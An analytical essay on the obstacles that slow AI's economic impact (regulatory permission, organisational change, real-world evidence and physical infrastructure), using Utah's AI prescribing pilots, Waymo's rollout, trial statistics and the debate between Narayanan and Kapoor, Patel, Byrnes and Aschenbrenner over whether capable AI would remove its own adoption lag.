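A task can remain a bottleneck for different reasons. An insurer may need a claims handler to sign every decision because a regulator requires it, while repairs to flooded kitchens are delayed because the town has too few builders. The regulator could drop its rule in an afternoon, but training enough builders would take years, and any robots that replaced them would have to be manufactured.

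Obstacles to AI's impact are easier to compare if we sort them by what would remove them:

- A permission limit ends when someone consents, such as a regulator, a licensing body, an insurer, the owner of some data or the voters of a county.
- A reorganisation limit ends when people change how they work.
- A knowledge limit ends when experiments or experience in the real world supply facts that nobody could work out in advance.
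- A physical limit ends when someone has built the power stations, chips, factories or robots.

Most real delays combine several of these, so removing one limit may achieve little until the others go too.

### Permission: AI prescribing in Utah

According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), neither state nor federal law in the US technically allows AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived the requirements for companies that sign an agreement with its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

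Doctronic was the first company to prescribe this way. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes how a Utah resident picks a medicine from a list of about 190, answers a few questions and pays $4 for a renewal. A second company, Nolla Health, won approval for an AI that issues first prescriptions for acne. Its pilot runs until 5 October 2027, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from preapproved skin treatments and does not handle severe acne.

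In both pilots, physicians step back in stages.

| Stage | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla Health (acne) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians review before the prescription goes out | First 250 requests in each group of medicines | First 100 patients |
| Physicians review afterwards | Next 1,000 requests in each group | 500 patients, with daily reviews |
| Final stage | The AI calls a clinician only when its own rules require it | Physicians check a sample every week |

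Use has been light so far. Doctronic received 2,317 requests between January and September 2026, or eight to nine a day, and its AI completed fewer than 600 of them. The company reports 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events. Utah has asked ten volunteer clinicians to review the results. In 13 of the renewals reviewed, both physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern.

Approval from one body does not bind the others. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July, Utah's medical board wanted the state to halt the Doctronic pilot. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state can waive its own laws but not federal ones. It is unclear, for example, whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA approval.

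A more accurate AI would give all these bodies better reason to consent, but it would not answer every objection. Some medicines on Doctronic's list are safe only if the patient has regular blood tests. According to an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, the public documents do not show that the system can access laboratory results or physicians' notes. However capable the model is, it cannot take account of test results it does not have, so whoever controls the records must also give permission for access.

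### Reorganisation: reading a scan twice

Much of what an organisation knows exists only in its employees' habits, so an outsider cannot just install an AI and leave. Narayanan and Kapoor note in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that OpenAI now sends engineers to work with customers. At the tractor maker John Deere, these engineers have worked directly with farmers on AI that gives pesticide advice tailored to each farm.

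Even people who know how to use a tool may have reasons, such as legal risk, to keep their old routine. In a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, participants considered a malpractice claim against a radiologist. About 75% sided against the radiologist who had read the scan once, after an AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it before the flag. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes this study and a related one.

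Suppose a radiologist needs six minutes to read a scan alone and four with the AI's flag in view. If the radiologist reads the scan alone first and then spends two minutes checking the flag, each scan takes eight minutes, two more than without the AI. Patients may still benefit because the AI catches bleeds that the radiologist missed, but the hospital doesn't get more scans read.

A draft law that Utah's AI office published on 24 November 2026 would create a similar constraint. It distinguishes AI that advises a clinician from AI that acts before a clinician has reviewed its output or with no meaningful review at all. For a review to be meaningful, a licensed clinician must judge the particular output for the particular patient before it takes effect. Checking a sample would not count, and neither would a review by someone with too many outputs and too little time. If a proper review takes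 two minutes, then 1,000 outputs a day require

1,000 × 2 / 60 ≈ 33 hours

of clinicians' time, however fast the AI produces them. To save those hours, a hospital would need a special agreement with the state.

More capable AI could require less reorganisation than earlier technologies did. *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts essay about Narayanan and Kapoor's views, suggests that AI might adapt itself to a job, whereas firms had to restructure jobs around earlier machines. For instance, an insurer has less urgent need to replace a thirty-year-old database if an AI agent can read it through the same screens that employees use.

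Jurors' attitudes might also shift as AI improves. In the related study, 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% did, but this fell to 48.8% among those who knew that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. If real jurors reason like this, overruling an AI will become riskier as its false alarms become rarer, and radiologists will have more reason to defer to it. Reactions to a written case are only a rough guide to what a jury would decide after a trial.

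### Knowledge: road miles and patient-years

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, needed about three hours of training to play chess better than any human. It could learn by playing against itself because the rules of chess fully describe the game. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers had to discover on real streets what could go wrong. For example, idle taxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, honked at one another in a car park in the middle of the night.

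Developers also need road miles to show that the cars are safe. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet drives n miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. To show that it is safer than human drivers, the fleet would therefore have to cover

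3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. Ten thousand cars would take about six and a half weeks. The evidence comes in much faster once the fleet is large, but regulators and developers have good reason to keep it small until they have some evidence. Developers can make the early stage shorter by studying minor crashes, which are far more common than deaths.

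Waymo now seems to be past the slowest part of its rollout. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that its driverless service reached 14 cities on 2 September 2026, when it began gradually admitting riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Six weeks later, anyone in San Diego, Tampa or San Antonio could book a ride (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that at the end of October the company was adding that coverage in five areas within a week. Waymo can use what its cars learned in other cities each time it enters a new one.

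Medical research faces a harder version of this problem, because some effects take time to appear in any patient. Moderna and US government scientists settled the design of a Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after China shared the virus's genetic sequence. The first volunteer received it on 16 March. The final trial, with about 30,000 people, began on 27 July, and the FDA authorised the vaccine on 18 December. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of more than eleven months. Even this was exceptionally fast, because governments paid for much of the work and infections were common enough to give a quick result.

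The length of a trial depends on how often patients fall ill and how well the drug works. In a standard trial with two equal groups, the number of illnesses that researchers have to observe is roughly

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln r)²,

where r is the risk with the drug divided by the risk without it. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the usual standards of proof: a 5% chance of seeing an effect where none exists, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Suppose a drug cuts the yearly risk of a heart attack from 2% to 1.5%, so r is 0.75. Researchers then need to see 379 heart attacks. Ten thousand patients would have about 175 a year, so the trial would take a little over two years.

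Better AI can shorten a trial by finding a better drug. If the drug halved the risk of a heart attack, 65 heart attacks would be enough, and a trial with the same number of patients would reach that total in about five months. But the AI could not use a five-month trial to rule out a side effect that appears after five years, unless it understood the human body well enough to predict that side effect from existing data.

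Researchers could also get faster answers by recruiting more people, but that would expose more of them to an unproven treatment. Second Thoughts quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the social costs of experiments, from drug tests to economic policy, put "hard limits" on how fast AI can gain new knowledge. They add that societies probably will not, and should not, allow such experiments to multiply rapidly. This second point is about permission, and a society that valued speed more could accept larger and riskier trials.

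### Physical limits: power, chips and data centres

An AI that could do the work of a million accountants is of limited use if its owner only has enough chips to run ten thousand copies. New chips and power take years to supply. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in *Queued Up* (2024) that a typical US power project completed in 2023 took nearly five years from requesting a grid connection, compared with under two years in 2008. Some of that time was spent on studies and approvals rather than construction.

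Shortages like these can hold back capability as well as impact, because developers train AI on the same kinds of chips they use to serve customers. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), says it is plausible that shortages of data or energy will slow AI progress before 2030. It says progress could also plausibly continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically.

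Local voters can make a physical shortage worse by rejecting data centres. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against them in nearly every local ballot measure. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Opponents objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

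These votes restrict construction in particular places, and a company can often build in the next county and still serve the same customers. The votes probably raise costs and cause delays more than they reduce total computing power, unless refusals become so common that few good sites remain. A more capable AI would not obviously change voters' minds, since they object to having the building nearby.

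Capability can stretch physical resources, however. Better algorithms get more work out of each chip. Waymo's taxis show both how much software can help and where that help stops. They gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, a record, but nearly half of the miles they now drive carry no passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. If half the miles are empty and better planning cuts this to a quarter, the same mileage carries passengers for

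0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5 times

the distance. Even perfect planning could only double it. After that, Waymo would need its cars to drive more miles or would have to buy more cars.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits

Narayanan lists eight "speed limits" that slow AI at different points between invention and adaptation. Grouping them by what would remove them gives a slightly different picture from his grouping by stage.

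| Speed limit | How it slows AI | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Herding | Researchers crowd into the same few ideas | None of the four, because it slows capability |
| Last-mile problem | An impressive model needs much more work before it can handle a real job | Knowledge and reorganisation |
| Capability versus reliability | The AI can do a task, but not dependably | Partly a missing capability, partly knowledge |
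| Diffusion | Developers learn from users, so slow uptake delays better products | Knowledge |
| Learning curves | People need time to learn how to use a tool | Reorganisation |
| Safety | People proceed cautiously where mistakes are costly | Knowledge and permission |
| Organisational changes | Firms have to rearrange work | Reorganisation |
| Laws and norms | Legislatures, courts and professions have to change the rules | Permission |

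None of the eight is a shortage of chips, power or robots, although the same slides recommend investment in energy infrastructure. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow impact therefore doesn't depend on physical shortages. If these shortages persist, they are another reason to expect delay.

Their main argument is that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so an AI cannot overcome them by improving its own design. This is largely right for permission and physical limits, provided the AI and its owner respect a refusal. It is less convincing for reorganisation, since a better-designed AI may need less reorganisation around it. Knowledge limits fall in between, because an AI that learns more from each mile or patient needs fewer of them but still needs some.

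Narayanan and Kapoor also say that these limits should lie outside AI systems. Second Thoughts concludes that their view rests mostly on a prediction that no fast path leads to AI general enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and on people choosing to keep humans in charge and not abandon safety measures for speed. History can support the prediction, but it cannot guarantee that people will make that choice. Expecting regulators to slow AI down is a forecast about their decisions, and it could be wrong.

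### Mathematics and medicine

AI changed mathematics within months in 2026. According to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI by late November. STOC, the leading conference in the neighbouring field of theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its two previous editions. Its public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November, even though the organisers had limited each author to five.

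Mathematicians face few of the limits that slow AI's impact in other fields. They don't need a licence to ask an AI for a proof, and a wrong proof doesn't harm a patient as a wrong treatment can. A computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language, so mathematicians don't have to wait years to learn whether it is correct. The only equipment they need is a connection to a remote data centre.

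The remaining limits are mostly about reorganisation. People still have to understand results and judge which ones matter. STOC's programme committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. STOC now requires a video for each submission in which an author explains the work. The number of experts able to evaluate submissions can't double in a year the way submissions can. AI has therefore changed how many papers people write much more abruptly than how much mathematics they understand.

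Medicine has all four kinds of limit, and several apply to the same decision. Narayanan and Kapoor point to malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation as overlapping protections against doctors handing their decisions to a chatbot. Utah had to waive some of its rules before Doctronic's AI could renew prescriptions, and nine months later the AI had completed fewer than 600 renewals.

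Obstacles explain only part of the difference between mathematics and medicine. AI is unusually good at mathematics partly because developers can train it on problems whose answers a computer can check. Checkable answers therefore remove the knowledge limit and also speed up gains in capability. AI may still be bad at parts of a doctor's work, such as examining patients and noticing what they have not mentioned.

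A fairer comparison is between tasks within medicine. Doctors readily took up AI for transcribing notes, which requires no new law, but few were asking it for second opinions by 2024. The difference in risk probably explains much of this, though transcription is also easier for AI to do well.

### Unreliability as a missing capability

Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 insurance decisions and gets 20 wrong. If nobody can tell which 20, a person has to check all 1,000. The system cannot yet do the whole job, though it may look as if the insurer is slow to adopt a capable system. Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that leading AI systems still had trouble recovering from basic errors in longer tasks.

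For most of the two decades that companies have spent developing self-driving cars, none had a car that could drive itself safely through a city. The delay was therefore mainly in capability, although critics of fast forecasts often cite it as evidence that AI spreads slowly. Waymo's expansion in 2026 is better evidence of how fast a working system spreads. It has been quick compared with the previous twenty years, but it is still happening one group of cities at a time.

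The distinction between reliability and outside obstacles is less clear when a system is reliable but nobody knows it yet. Second Thoughts quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a tool that the health-software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alarms. After that, a hospital has good reason to demand evidence from real wards before it adopts another tool, even if the next one is excellent.

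Such evidence can take a long time to collect. By the same rule that Kalra and Paddock applied to cars, a first stage of 100 acne patients with no serious errors would show only that the true error rate was probably below 3%. If the next 500 patients also had none, the limit would fall to 0.5%. To show that serious errors occur in fewer than one prescription in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 prescriptions without one. At the rate at which Doctronic received requests between January and September, that would take almost ten years:

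30,000 / 2,317 × 9 months ≈ 117 months.

A more reliable AI would not shorten this wait much, because this method would need 30,000 cases to validate even a perfect system. Permitting wider use would shorten it, since more patients would use the system. Officials who insist on strong evidence before they allow wide use may therefore wait a long time, unless they accept tests on old cases or evidence from other states.

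### When competition wears permission away

A refusal has less effect if a rival can get permission elsewhere. Second Thoughts suggests that startups, lightly regulated countries or companies that disregard the rules, as Uber disregarded taxi laws, might outcompete cautious organisations, which would then have to follow or lose customers. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that safety will still limit the pace, partly through regulation and partly because companies fear lawsuits and their customers want reliable products.

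Events in American medicine support both sides. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Doctronic plans to expand to other states and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined Utah's pilots. The federal government is also relaxing some of its rules. From 28 December 2026, certified health-record systems will no longer have to disclose how their predictive tools were built and how well they perform. A draft bill from Senator Bill Cassidy would have Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, test paying for AI that performs a clinical function on its own.

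Utah has allowed AI to do more, but it has also become stricter about who pays for mistakes. Doctronic's terms of service cap damages and require individual arbitration, according to the researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Utah's later contract with Nolla, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids terms that limit the company's liability for harm from its AI's outputs. Under the draft law, anyone who controls an AI that acts before a clinician reviews its output, including the developer, would be liable for malpractice in the same way as a health care provider. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of them.

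The draft would move part of the decision from regulators to companies and their insurers. If the AI is safe, liability costs little and a company can expand quickly, but if it makes expensive mistakes, insurers will raise their prices or refuse cover, even if the state is eager to attract the business. A more capable AI would loosen this kind of limit more than it would loosen an outright ban.

Competition between places also weakens local control over some activities more than others. A company refused permission for a data centre in one county can build it in another and still serve customers in the first. But Doctronic's patients have to confirm that they live in Utah, so a neighbouring state that forbids AI prescribing keeps most of its control until its own residents or clinics demand a change.

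Unlike a finished power station or a known trial result, permission can also be withdrawn. Nolla's agreement lasts only twelve months and can end sooner if the law changes and the parties cannot agree on new terms. Utah could stop the pilots after a serious accident, though other states could copy them if their safety record is good. The November votes on data centres show that consent can become harder to get as AI grows, because people who had no reason to object before begin to see its drawbacks.

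## Would highly capable AI remove its own adoption lag?

An insurer takes years to reorganise its claims process around a new tool, partly because its own staff have to do the work. A sufficiently capable AI might do much of it for them. It could read the manuals, rewrite the old database, ask claims handlers about unusual cases and draft letters to the regulator. If so, the long delays in adopting electricity and computers might be a poor guide to how fast such an AI would spread.

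The argument has four steps:

1. Past technologies spread slowly because people had to learn to use them and reorganise work around them.
2. A skilled person who arrives in a new country needs little of this from anyone else.
3. AGI could do whatever the newcomer does.
4. AGI would therefore spread quickly.

### Immigrants and substitutes

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, compares AGI to highly skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants. In a passage that Dwarkesh Patel (2025) quotes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Byrnes says that AGI will be able to do whatever these immigrants do to join the economy immediately.

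In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, Byrnes (2025) uses "AGI" to mean a bundle of chips, algorithms, electricity and perhaps remote-controlled robots that can do on its own what ambitious adults do, such as founding companies, doing research and learning new skills. He says it does not exist yet. This demanding definition makes the third step almost automatically true, because an AI that waited for someone to find it a use would not count as AGI. An AI that matched professionals at every cognitive task people gave it, but took no initiative, could still spread slowly.

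In 2024, a commenter on the essay *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* similarly argued that AI should take decades to join the economy if it is like other new technologies, but years, months or even weeks if it is like an educated and enterprising immigrant. Another commenter, who runs the website Gwern.net, thinks the speed depends on whether AI complements workers or replaces them. Illustrators may need decades to master new drawing software, but their customers can switch to an image generator in minutes. This commenter had been asking artists about decorative initial letters for the site, and stopped looking the night image generators became good enough.

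### Patel's claim that diffusion is an excuse

Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, applies the argument to today's models. He thinks AI has had little effect outside programming because the models lack the necessary abilities. He calls the common explanation, that technologies take time to spread, "cope", meaning an excuse for the models' shortcomings.

Patel thinks a truly humanlike AI would be easier to bring into a company than a person. It could read all of the company's messages and files in minutes and pick up what other copies had learned there. Hiring a person is risky, but an employer who had tested one copy of the AI would know what the next was like. Companies hire people all the time despite these difficulties, so he argues that if AI were as good as knowledge workers, companies would be spending trillions of dollars a year on it.

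Patel thinks the main missing ability is learning on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said she had to judge whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. But the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist has many other small tasks that change from day to day. Nobody would build a training programme for each, whereas a new colleague could learn them from a few remarks. Patel expects AI to need perhaps another five to ten years to match people at learning on the job.

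Patel is therefore less optimistic than many AI researchers about the next few years, but he expects a very large impact once models gain the abilities they lack. In a written version of the essay, he adds that the best knowledge workers produce a disproportionate share of the value in their fields, so the impact could be "quite explosive" when models match them.

### Aschenbrenner's sonic boom

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks slow adoption now could make the later change more abrupt. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that models will develop from chatbots into a "drop-in remote worker". It would join a company like a new employee, use the same software, message colleagues and work alone on a project for weeks. Earlier models would take a lot of tedious work to integrate into a business, and companies might still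 be doing that work when the drop-in worker made it unnecessary. Aschenbrenner calls this a "sonic boom" and expects the jump in economic value to be "somewhat discontinuous".

For example, suppose an insurer could spend 2026 to 2028 rebuilding its systems around the current model and save $2 million a year from 2029. In January 2028, a drop-in worker goes on sale that can use the old systems and saves $8 million a year from the start. The rebuild is now worthless, a year before it was due to finish. An insurer that expected this would not have started the rebuild, and its annual savings would go from nothing to $8 million.

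Waiting is risky, however. If the drop-in worker arrived only in January 2034, an insurer that had waited would have missed five years of savings, or $10 million. The size of the boom therefore depends partly on when companies expect AGI, and many do not expect it soon.

Davidson also argued that if AI goes from being able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them within a few years, companies will have no time to restructure jobs around the first fifth. AI that can take over a fifth of the work without restructuring may have to be almost as capable as AI that can take over everything. Even so, Davidson guessed that aligned AI would take about ten years to spread through the economy, because restructuring was not the only obstacle.

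Aschenbrenner also allowed for some delay, writing that regulation or society's choices could easily slow the use of AI in medicine and law, and that robotics might take longer than office work. He thought AI was on course by 2027 to automate basically all jobs that people can do remotely. So far, intermediate models have earned more than a pure "sonic boom" would suggest. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion a year by August. A drop-in worker could still cause a large jump, but earlier models would already have delivered some of its value.

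### How much of the old delay was about people

Some delays that look like slow adoption were delays in making the technology good enough. *Big tech transitions are slow* gives the example of the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical one in 1712 to pump water out of mines. It moved back and forth, which suited a pump but not a mill, so early factory owners used engines to lift water to turn a water wheel. It also burned so much fuel that it was practical mainly at coal mines. Engineers needed about a century to make engines light and powerful enough for ships and locomotives. Steam engines never became light enough for most farms, and horses were still pulling ploughs two hundred years after Newcomen.

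This history supports Patel's suspicion that people blame diffusion when the real problem is missing capabilities. But it weakens the first step of the argument, because learning and reorganisation were not the only causes of delay. Electrification also had to wait for power stations, regional networks and new buildings, which even a workforce of geniuses would have needed time to build.

One commenter on the essay suggests thinking of adoption as a number of hours of skilled engineering, which AI could supply for itself. Suppose an insurer needs 24 months to move its claims work to AI. It spends 15 of them on programming, testing and rewriting procedures, and nine waiting for a regulator's decision and for old contracts with repair firms to run out. If AI does the first part thirty times as fast, the whole change takes

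15 / 30 + 9 = 9.5 months.

This is two and a half times as fast as before. Even an infinitely fast AI could not bring the total time below nine months unless it also shortened the waiting.

### What a skilled newcomer relies on

Newcomers can start quickly because other people have already arranged a great deal for them, beginning with permission to work. The United States caps H-1B visas for skilled workers at 85,000 a year, according to Columbia Business School. An immigrant who starts a job the week after landing may have waited years for the visa, and the comparison leaves out that wait.

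Integration can also be slow after arrival. Skilled migrants often report bad experiences at work that hinder their integration, according to an introduction to research on them from Social Science Space (2020). One commenter on *Big tech transitions are slow* doubts that the median immigrant integrates notably within months. Someone who moves to a senior post at a large bank and soon runs an important desk is a rare exception. Byrnes has such exceptional people in mind, so this objection does not refute him, but his comparison therefore requires an AI with unusual initiative and judgement.

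Employers also have reasons to trust a new employee that do not yet apply to AI. A claims handler can hold a professional licence, has references the employer can check, and may lose their career over a serious mistake. If an AI makes the mistake, its developer or the insurer using it has to answer for it. They can settle who is responsible in a contract, as Utah did with Nolla, but they have to negotiate the contract and find someone to insure the risk.

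Finally, a newcomer usually fills a vacancy that an employer has designed for one person. A drop-in AI could fill that vacancy only if the whole job could be done remotely. Epoch AI used the language model GPT-4o to classify the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and found that people could do about 34% of them remotely. All five of the most important tasks were remote in only about 13% of occupations. In most other occupations, an employer would have to split the job between the AI and a person who does the in-person work, which is the kind of reorganisation that, according to the argument, AGI would not need.

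Some immigrants do not need a job opening because they create their own work. Foreign-born workers are more likely than native-born workers to own a business, according to IZA World of Labor. An AI that could found a company, as Byrnes imagines, might likewise not have to wait for an existing employer to create a role for it.

### Millions of identical newcomers

A company can hire one more person without changing anything else, but adding a million copies of an AI would require other changes. A developer with enough chips could make those copies available in a day. At 85,000 a year, the United States would need almost 12 years to admit a million people on H-1B visas, which would give voters time to see the effects and change the policy.

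Copies of an AI also share its faults. If one of an insurer's 100 claims handlers misreads an exclusion for empty houses, about 1% of claims are at risk. Replacing all 100 with copies of an AI that makes the same mistake puts every claim at risk. Patel counts this uniformity as an advantage in hiring, but it is also a reason to test the AI for longer before handing over a whole department.

Evidence about one copy of an AI model applies to every copy, so a second insurer can learn far more from the first insurer's year with a particular model than from its year with a particular employee. This could make later adoption very quick if the developer does not replace the model in the meantime. But developers now release new models every few months, and a cautious buyer has to decide how much of the old evidence applies to the new model.

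### Limits outside the system and AI-run competitors

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that AI cannot remove limits outside itself applies here too, and they extend it to AI that improves its own design. However, they concede in a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their whole thesis could be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each system helps to build a better one.

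Their objection is strongest where adoption requires someone's consent. An AGI can complete a licence application perfectly, but the regulator still has to grant the licence. But capability could make consent easier to get. Davidson suggested that a superhuman aligned AI might persuade regulators in good faith to allow its wider use to cure diseases. Officials would also have more to lose by refusing if people in the next state were already receiving the cure.

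Competition offers another way round slow organisations. Suppose an AI-run insurer gets a licence and each year wins over a fifth of the customers who remain with older companies. Its share of the market after five years is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%,

and after ten years it is 89%. If it won over half of the remaining customers each year, it would have 97% after five years. The older insurers would not have to reorganise at all for AI to take over the industry. The lag would depend on how fast customers switch, and on how fast regulators license new insurers and investors supply the reserves to pay claims.

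This answer works well for reorganisation, because a new company has no old habits to change, but less well for permission, since a new insurer needs the same licence as an old one. Competition can also spread AI quickly without making society much better off. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that in legal services and scientific research, productivity gains tend to feed an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to file ten times as many documents, adoption has been fast, but the court may take just as long to reach a decision.

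### Patel's claim a year later

The Remote Labor Index measures something close to what a drop-in remote worker would have to do. AI agents attempt real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and the score is the share of results at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) reported 2.5% for the best agent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

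The low score in 2025 supports Patel's view of the models he was writing about. A client had little reason to use an agent that failed 39 times out of 40, so we don't need slow diffusion to explain why few did. The rise since then is harder to reconcile with his remark that models become more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. He could reply that a freelance project comes with a written brief and needs little knowledge of a particular company, so an agent could do well on the index and still be unable to learn a job over six months.

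A simple example shows what clients should now do. Suppose a project costs $500 from a freelancer. Trying an AI first costs $60, mostly for the client's time in checking the result, and the client hires the freelancer if the AI fails. The attempt pays for itself if the chance of success is above

60 / 500 = 12%.

The attempt saves $12.50 on average at 2.5%, which is less than it costs, and about $206 at 41.3%, which is more than three times its cost. If Patel is right, clients with projects like this should switch within months of the improvement, and freelancers should soon see fewer orders. If diffusion is the main obstacle, most clients will keep hiring freelancers for years even though trying an AI first would be cheaper. Projects whose results are hard to check are a poor test, because a client who has to redo the work to find the mistakes saves nothing.

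Patel's view also implies that adoption should depend on what the AI can do, not on who is buying it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Patel a counterexample in a February 2026 interview. Any programmer can easily set up Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but start-ups adopt it many months before a large food company does. At the large company, lawyers and security staff have to approve it. Executives have to justify spending perhaps $50 million and then plan how to introduce the tool to 3,000 programmers. Both kinds of company can buy the same product, so missing capabilities cannot easily explain the difference. Amodei's account of the delay is fairly credible because he would gain from telling investors that companies adopt his products instantly.

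Patel accepted that this might cause a slight slowdown. Amodei, for his part, agreed that AI had not yet reached that level, and said that everyone in Washington would know if it had. He expects diffusion to be much faster than for any earlier technology, though not instant. Even very powerful AI, he thinks, might increase revenue by three to five times a year, or perhaps ten. Starting from $105 billion, revenue would pass $10 trillion after about

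ln(95) / ln(3) ≈ 4.1 years

if it tripled every year, and after two years if it grew tenfold. A lag of two to four years would be very short by historical standards, but it would still give governments some time to respond.

Patel, who used revenue as his own yardstick, wrote in December 2025 that AGI would earn 10,000 times as much as AI companies then did. He expected their revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. You and Bye report that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year, the gap shrank from about 1,000 times to less than 300 times over those months. Anthropic's annualized revenue then rose from a reported $65 billion at the end of July to about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion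 Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). At that pace it would grow about 2.4 times in a year, much more slowly than in early 2026, when it more than tripled in three months.

Such growth shows that customers can greatly increase their spending within months when models improve, as Patel would expect. But revenue could stay far below the wage bill even after AI reached human level. If competition between developers pushed the price of a $60,000 job down to $600, they would earn only $600 million for replacing a million workers whose wages had totaled $60 billion. Low revenue is therefore weaker evidence of missing capabilities than Patel suggests.

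### Remote work by AI, physical work by people

Even if AI removed its own adoption lag for office work, people would still have to do physical work, such as repairing kitchens. Epoch AI estimated how much output could grow in that situation. Its model combines remote work and physical work in a production function with constant elasticity of substitution. It assumes that remote work starts at 34% of the total, that AI multiplies it by 100 to 1,000, and that half of the displaced remote workers move to physical jobs.

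In the cautious case, with an elasticity σ of 0.5, US output roughly doubles. We can check this by hand. Of every 100 workers, 66 did physical work before, and 17 of the other 34 now join them. With almost unlimited remote work, output grows by a factor of

(83 / 66) × 1 / (1 − 0.34) ≈ 1.9.

In the optimistic case σ is 10, so remote work can readily replace physical work, and output grows more than tenfold. Epoch AI's analyst considers this case more likely.

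The table adds results for the lower values of σ that Jones and Tonetti used for tasks in general. The last two columns compare the gain with a trend of 2% a year, assuming that the whole gain arrives over ten years and that AI is the only source of growth.

| Elasticity σ | Output as a multiple of the old level | Annual growth over ten years | Years ahead of the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 3.4% | 7 |
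| 0.3 | 1.5 | 4.2% | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 6.7% | 23 |
| 10 | More than 10 | More than 25% | More than 100 |

By AI Impacts' standard, the same technology could produce no discontinuity in output, a moderate one or a large one, depending on how well remote work can replace physical work.

Epoch AI bases its high estimate of σ partly on the Covid-19 pandemic. Roughly a third of US workers switched to working remotely, yet output fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and much of that fall may have come from people who stopped working altogether. This is weak evidence for a high σ because it shows only that many people could do their existing tasks from home. Accountants at home were still doing accounts, while builders and warehouse staff kept working in person, so the pandemic did not show that more accounting could make up for less building. Epoch AI acknowledges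 a similar alternative explanation, that the share of work people can do remotely is very large, and argues that this would also make the effect of automation large.

Its other evidence comes from studies of how easily skilled and unskilled labour can replace each other. A review of 682 estimates found that most lay between 1 and 3, and that the true value might be about 4 after correcting for publication bias. But skill is a poor proxy for whether a job can be done remotely, since surgeons have to be in the room and many call-centre workers could work from anywhere. Epoch AI treats 0.5, a common value for how easily people swap food for other goods, as a pessimistic lower limit, but Jones and Tonetti prefer lower values.

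The model also leaves out buildings, machines and energy, which would limit output if they did not grow too. But it also leaves out discoveries that AI might make, including better robots, which could eventually end the shortage of physical labor.

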